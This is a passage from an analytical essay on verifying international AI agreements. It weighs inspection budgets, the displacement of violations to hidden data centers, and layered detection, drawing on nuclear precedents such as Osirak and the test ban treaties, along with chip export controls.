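Supporters of strict limits reply that governments would accept more searching if they were frightened enough. Khrushchev wrote his letter two months after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to war, but he only returned to roughly the three inspections he had offered in 1960. The missile treaty supports their argument better, since the Soviet Union agreed to inspections it had resisted for decades. But Coe and Vaynman attribute that change largely to Soviet leaders concluding that their military was using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspections would do little harm.

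How much inspection is needed also depends on the kind of danger states see in AI. In the formula above, a greater shared danger raises *S*, the value of keeping the agreement, which makes cheating easier to deter. But if a government believes that a secret lead in AI would let it dominate its rivals, *G* rises too. In the earlier example, the rival needed an 88 percent chance of detection. If the government came to doubt that it could control the model it was secretly training, and *G* fell from 50 to 20, a chance of about 13 percent would be enough. States that see advanced AI as a threat to everyone could therefore manage with far fewer inspections than states that see it as a way to gain an advantage over rivals. Daley argues that the leading country has little reason to accept monitoring if it expects its lead to last. Trump's reluctance in September to add guardrails that might cost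 the United States its lead suggests that Washington still sees AI largely as a source of advantage.

Governments could use practice searches to find out how much access they can tolerate before they have to decide how much to allow. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, 25 years after the two countries had failed to agree on inspecting the sites of suspicious tremors. A practice search of an old data center, with a few real chips hidden among dummy servers, would be much less risky.

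## Whether close monitoring pushes violations elsewhere, and how to divide a budget

Governments will accept only limited inspection, and the verifying body will have limited money. If it spends most of that money closely monitoring declared data centers, a state that still wants to train a forbidden model may train it in a hidden data center. Criminologists call this displacement. When police patrol one street, burglars may move to the next, but some give up instead, and others steal less because the next street is harder to rob. Inspectors dividing a budget need to know which of these responses to expect from a state.

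### When extra monitoring only moves the cheating

A state planning a violation will choose the route with the best prospects, weighing the value of success against the risk of detection. Listner, Canty and colleagues, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, modeled this choice for nuclear inspections. They treat each way of obtaining bomb material as a path made up of steps. Experts grade every step from 0 to 3 for difficulty, time and cost, and the average grades add up to a length for the whole path. Success on the shortest path is worth 1 to the state, and success on a path twice as long is worth half as much. For each path,

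expected gain = value of success × (1 − *p*) − penalty × *p*,

where *p* is the chance that inspectors detect the violation. If no path has a positive gain, the state does better to comply.

The same formula can describe an AI agreement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that training a forbidden model at a declared site is worth 1. Training it at a hidden data center is worth 0.6, because that is slower and more expensive. The penalty for either is 1, and inspectors detect 10 percent of violations at hidden sites. Training at the hidden site then has an expected gain of 0.44.

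If nobody monitors the declared sites, the state cheats there and gains 1. Better monitoring reduces that gain until, at a detection rate of 28 percent, cheating at a declared site and cheating at a hidden one are equally attractive. Above that rate the state cheats at a hidden site instead, so raising detection at declared sites from 28 to 95 percent changes only where the violation happens.

However, the state moves its violations to hidden sites only because it still expects to gain from them there. If inspectors could detect at least 38 percent of violations at hidden sites, the expected gain would be zero or less, and a state that could no longer cheat at its declared sites would have no good alternative.

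### What a state loses by hiding

Monitoring reduces a state's expected gain from cheating even when the state moves its cheating elsewhere. In the example, the expected gain fell from 1 to 0.44 before the state changed routes. Hirsch made a similar case for the Additional Protocol, which could not rule out a secret weapons program but would make one more expensive and much more likely to be discovered and fail.

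To secretly build a the equal of a declared site with 100,000 H100s, a state would have to spend around $4 billion and conceal the construction, the power supply and the workers. It might settle for 5,000 chips in an existing factory, but then a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take two months instead of three days, which would give other countries more time to notice.

A state that filled a warehouse with chips before the agreement began has already paid most of these costs. Hiding also makes a violation harder to stop. Inspectors at a declared site know which building to disconnect from the grid, but a government that learns of a hidden project from an intercepted message may still not know where it is.

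### Why Iraq hid its program

Iraq began its secret enrichment program just after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, although advocates of wider searches often cite Iraq as a state that built elsewhere to avoid inspectors.

Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that Iraq's Osiraq reactor would have been a poor source of plutonium. The US Congressional Research Service estimated at the time that Iraq would probably have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough for one bomb, even if it evaded every inspection. Israel estimated that Iraq could make about a bomb's worth a year. But French technicians worked at the reactor and filed daily reports. To make enough plutonium for one weapon, Iraqi staff would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. They would also have used more fuel than normal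 research required, and France could have stopped supplying it.

Oversight therefore gave Iraq a reason to look elsewhere, and some evidence suggests that Iraqi scientists saw it that way. Khidhir Hamza, who had worked in the nuclear program, said that Iraq decided to build a small secret reactor because the IAEA's restrictions were too tight. That would be direct evidence of displacement, but Hamza is an unreliable witness. Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programs, called him a "professional liar", and Albright, who had written an article with Hamza, came to think he exaggerated. The timing also casts doubt on Hamza's explanation, because Iraq started work on the secret reactor only in 1985, after France had declined to rebuild Osirak.

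Interviews with Jafar Dhia Jafar, who later ran the program, and other scientists are better evidence. *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, by Bennett Ramberg for the Arms Control Association, cites research based on these interviews, which found that the program lacked direction just before the bombing and needed larger facilities "not subject to external oversight and safeguards". So Iraq had a motive to hide before June 1981 but had done little to act on it.

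*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), the study behind Ramberg's account, concluded that the bombing triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. Saddam Hussein released Jafar from prison that September and put him to work on it. Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Dillon and Baute's figure of over $3 billion is probably closer to the true cost, but even that would be a large increase.

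Iraq's precautions also suggest that it feared aircraft more than inspectors. According to Reiter, the Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise factories, hide sources of heat from reconnaissance, and design buildings they could repair quickly after a bombing. To deceive the IAEA's inspectors, Iraq needed only to appear cooperative. Jafar argued, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," and persuaded Saddam to remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

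Reiter concedes that effective inspections might eventually have driven Iraq into secrecy too, though probably later. The case is therefore fairly weak evidence that monitoring drives violations into hiding, and much stronger evidence that bombing a declared site does. The same could happen under AI agreements that allow military strikes, as the MIRI draft does. A government that expected its rivals to misuse this power might hide even data centers that broke no rule.

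Iraq also shows that hiding a program can slow it down. Braut-Hegghammer found that the attack forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarizing the study, adds that greater secrecy slowed the work. After ten years Iraq still had no bomb, although poor management was also to blame. But Reiter cites an estimate by Albright that, without the 1991 war, Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995 and would have been producing enough for three a year by 1997.

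A delay might protect other countries less with AI than with nuclear weapons. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb did not fall much between 1981 and 1991, whereas the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year. A state that spends two years preparing a hidden data center could end up needing only a small fraction of the chips it planned for.

### Underground tests and smuggled chips

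The 1963 test ban left underground nuclear tests legal, so the United States and the Soviet Union moved almost all their testing underground. They went on to carry out more than a thousand tests between them. Developers might likewise comply with an agreement by moving to data centers slightly below its size limit.

The ban still greatly reduced radioactive fallout, and it probably helped limit the size of explosions. The Soviet Union had set off a bomb of about 50 megatons in the atmosphere in 1961, while the largest underground test, an American one in 1971, was about 5 megatons. Some of that difference reflects a military preference for smaller warheads on more accurate missiles.

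American export controls on AI chips provide more recent evidence. Since the controls began in 2022, Chinese developers have used smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips, and chips they rent in other countries. The chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 alone amounted to one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026, according to Tavenner. The Commerce Department's rule on renting came only in November 2026.

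Nobody can say what share of the lost sales moved to these other routes, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls.

A government's choices would also differ from a smuggler's. A government that broke a promise to limit its own AI development would risk sanctions and the collapse of the agreement, but it could use its police and secret services to protect a hidden project, which smugglers can't do.

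### Dividing the money between two routes

Suppose, for illustration, that an inspectorate puts all its effort into declared sites and would detect 95 percent of violations there, but only 10 percent at hidden sites. If it moves some of that effort to searching for hidden sites, it might detect 80 percent of violations at declared sites and 45 percent at hidden ones. A hidden site is the safer choice for a cheat in both cases, but the chance of detection there rises from 10 to 45 percent.

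| Division of effort | Detection at declared sites | Detection at hidden sites | Risk on the cheat's safer route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on declared sites | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Split | 80% | 45% | 45% |

The inspectorate has given up 15 percentage points at declared sites to gain 35 at hidden ones. If it could keep trading at that rate, the two figures would meet at about 70 percent. In practice they would probably meet lower, because searchers would follow their best leads first and each further search would find less.

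The two chances of detection don't have to be equal either. With the values used earlier, inspectors can deter a violation at a declared site if they have at least a 50 percent chance of detecting it. At a hidden site, where success is worth less to the state, 38 percent is enough. The split meets both conditions. If the penalty were half as severe, the required chances would rise to 67 and 55 percent, and the state would build the hidden site. An agreement with weak sanctions therefore needs more inspection, and if the budget is small, there may be no way to divide it that deters both violations.

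False alarms can also weaken deterrence. Listner and colleagues include them in their model because an honest state that is falsely accused gains less from complying. At a 45 percent chance of detection, building a hidden site has an expected gain of −0.12. If a false accusation lowers a state's payoff by 0.5 and honest states have a 30 percent chance of facing one, complying is worth −0.15, so the state would do slightly better to cheat. Extra searches are not worth funding if they mostly produce false accusations.

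### Setting priorities without reliable numbers

Inspectors have a much better idea of what they can detect at declared sites. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization* (Ward and Schneider, 2016) used a model of this kind to divide a limited budget within and between nuclear facilities, and simulated violations at a centrifuge plant. An AI inspectorate could similarly install cameras and meters at a test data center, ask a team to cheat, and count how often the instruments detected the cheating.

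Hidden sites are harder to model. As Listner and colleagues point out, a secret plant could be anywhere in a country, clues to it could turn up anywhere in the world, and inspectors may not know in advance which clues matter. An inspectorate may therefore find it easier to get money for another camera, whose effect it can show, than for an analyst whose value nobody can measure.

Listner and colleagues suggest four methods, the simplest of which assumes that hidden sites are as easy to detect as declared ones. Inspectors would then detect 90 percent of violations if they used every available search method, and 45 percent if they used half of them. The researchers admit that hardly anyone could check this assumption. It is also implausible for AI, since a full search for 5,000 chips in an ordinary factory would surely do worse than a full inspection of a known building. Another method is to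 count past successes and failures, but there are few nuclear cases and no known cases involving an AI agreement.

It is better to test a budget against a range of guesses. If the split in the example raised detection at hidden sites to only 20 percent, instead of 45, it would still double a cheat's risk of being caught. Some spending on search is therefore easy to justify when inspectors do almost no searching, but a particular figure, such as 30 or 40 percent of the budget, is much harder to justify.

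The IAEA (2014) described a more practical method to its board. For each state under comprehensive safeguards, analysts list the technically plausible paths to bomb material and set an objective for detecting each step. They give more priority to steps that would yield material ready for a weapon, that appear on many paths, or that inspectors are well placed to detect. The analysis considers what a state is able to do and does not judge its intentions. The agency's staff still use this method, and *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes a software tool that supports it.

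Analysts working on an AI agreement could list paths in the same way. Every path that uses a hidden site would include acquiring unreported chips, whether the state puts them in one building or fifty, so a chip inventory would rank high. A hidden site may also depend on permitted work at declared sites, so the paths are not independent.

The IAEA says its aim is to use effort well within each state, not to move effort from one group of states to another. An AI inspectorate could likewise divide its effort differently in the United States and China while applying the same rules to both. The United States has far more computing to monitor at declared sites. In China, inspectors would need to spend more on monitoring domestic chip factories.

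### Several weak checks on one hidden site

Inspectors don't have to find a hidden data center by a single method. Suppose, again for illustration, that a state has to get past three independent checks. A chip inventory has a 40 percent chance of exposing the project, surveillance of buildings and power supplies has a 30 percent chance, and information from staff has a 30 percent chance. The state succeeds only if all three fail, so

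P(detection) = 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 71 percent.

None of the three checks would detect even half of violations alone, but together they would detect more. This is the best reason to pay for three mediocre methods before trying to perfect one. However, false alarms also accumulate. If each check has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm about an honest state, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent. Inspectors could treat one alarm as a reason to investigate and wait for a second before accusing anyone.

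The 71 percent also depends on the checks failing for unrelated reasons. One trick could defeat all three if, for example, a single ministry kept the national chip register, approved power connections and vetted the staff. The table shows the effect of such a shared weakness when each check alone still has the same 40 or 30 percent chance of success.

| Chance that one trick defeats all three checks | Chance of detecting the hidden site |
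|---|---|
| 0% | 71% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 40% | 55% |
| 60% | 40% |

In the last row, the second and third checks add nothing, because they succeed only when the chip inventory would have exposed the project anyway.

Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. They think any one of these, fully implemented, could verify compliance alone. But it is doubtful that all the layers are independent. A small team of loyal engineers could defeat both the whistleblower program and the interviews. Network taps and power meters measure different things, but if they share a sealed enclosure, tampering with it could make both fail.

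Different checks may also rely on the same office. Listner and colleagues divide information handling into planning, collecting, processing, analyzing and reporting. If each stage succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole process succeeds only 59 percent. When all three checks send their results to the same analysts, all three can fail if those analysts miss a connection in the evidence. An inspectorate could reduce the risk by having a second team review the raw evidence, and by getting some of it from sources the suspected state does not control, such as foreign memory makers' sales records.

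### When to move money from one approach to another

The right division of the budget depends first on how many chips are missing. An inventory discourages hiding even when it detects nothing, because a secret building is of little use to a state that can't get many chips. If a state could gather 20,000 H100s without inspectors noticing, those chips would need four years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP but only two weeks to reach 10²⁵. That many missing chips would justify a serious search under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, but hardly under one of 10²⁷.

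Lowering the limit does not always strengthen the case for searching for hidden data centers. If 100 chips were enough for a violation, doubling the search budget might hardly improve the chance of finding them. Inspectors would do better to spend the money on controlling new chips and keeping declared ones switched off. They should divide the budget according to how much another million dollars would improve detection, because the weakest check may be the one that money improves least.

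Warning time is the period between the first detectable step and the completed violation. At a declared site it can be as short as three days, so inspectors need instruments that work continuously. A monthly visit would probably come too late. A new hidden site might take a year to build and another two months to complete its training run. If searchers had a 4 percent chance of finding it each month, they would have a 44 percent chance of finding it before the run ended. If the building and chips were ready in advance, searchers would have only the last two months, and their chance would fall to 8 percent.

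A government in a hurry may therefore return to its declared sites, as Iraq did in August 1990, even if it has started many hidden ones. An inspectorate that had moved most of its staff to searching would be poorly prepared for this. Inspectorates should keep enough instruments at declared sites to notice a sudden violation, even when hidden sites seem more dangerous.

Failures in one approach can also weaken the others. Barnett maps how fifteen problems could cause or worsen one another. If a state learned to defeat the monitoring of declared sites, other states might refuse to accept any verification. Their refusal would make chips harder to track, and more untracked chips would make scattered training and efficient new methods more dangerous. A budget that neglects declared sites could therefore leave more for searchers to find.

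Barnett also judges that governments could reverse a monitoring failure or a refusal to accept inspection, but would struggle to recover if they lost track of existing chips. That is a good reason to spend heavily on the inventory at the start. Inspectors can add a better sensor to a declared site in the third year, but chips they failed to count in the first year may have changed hands several times by then.
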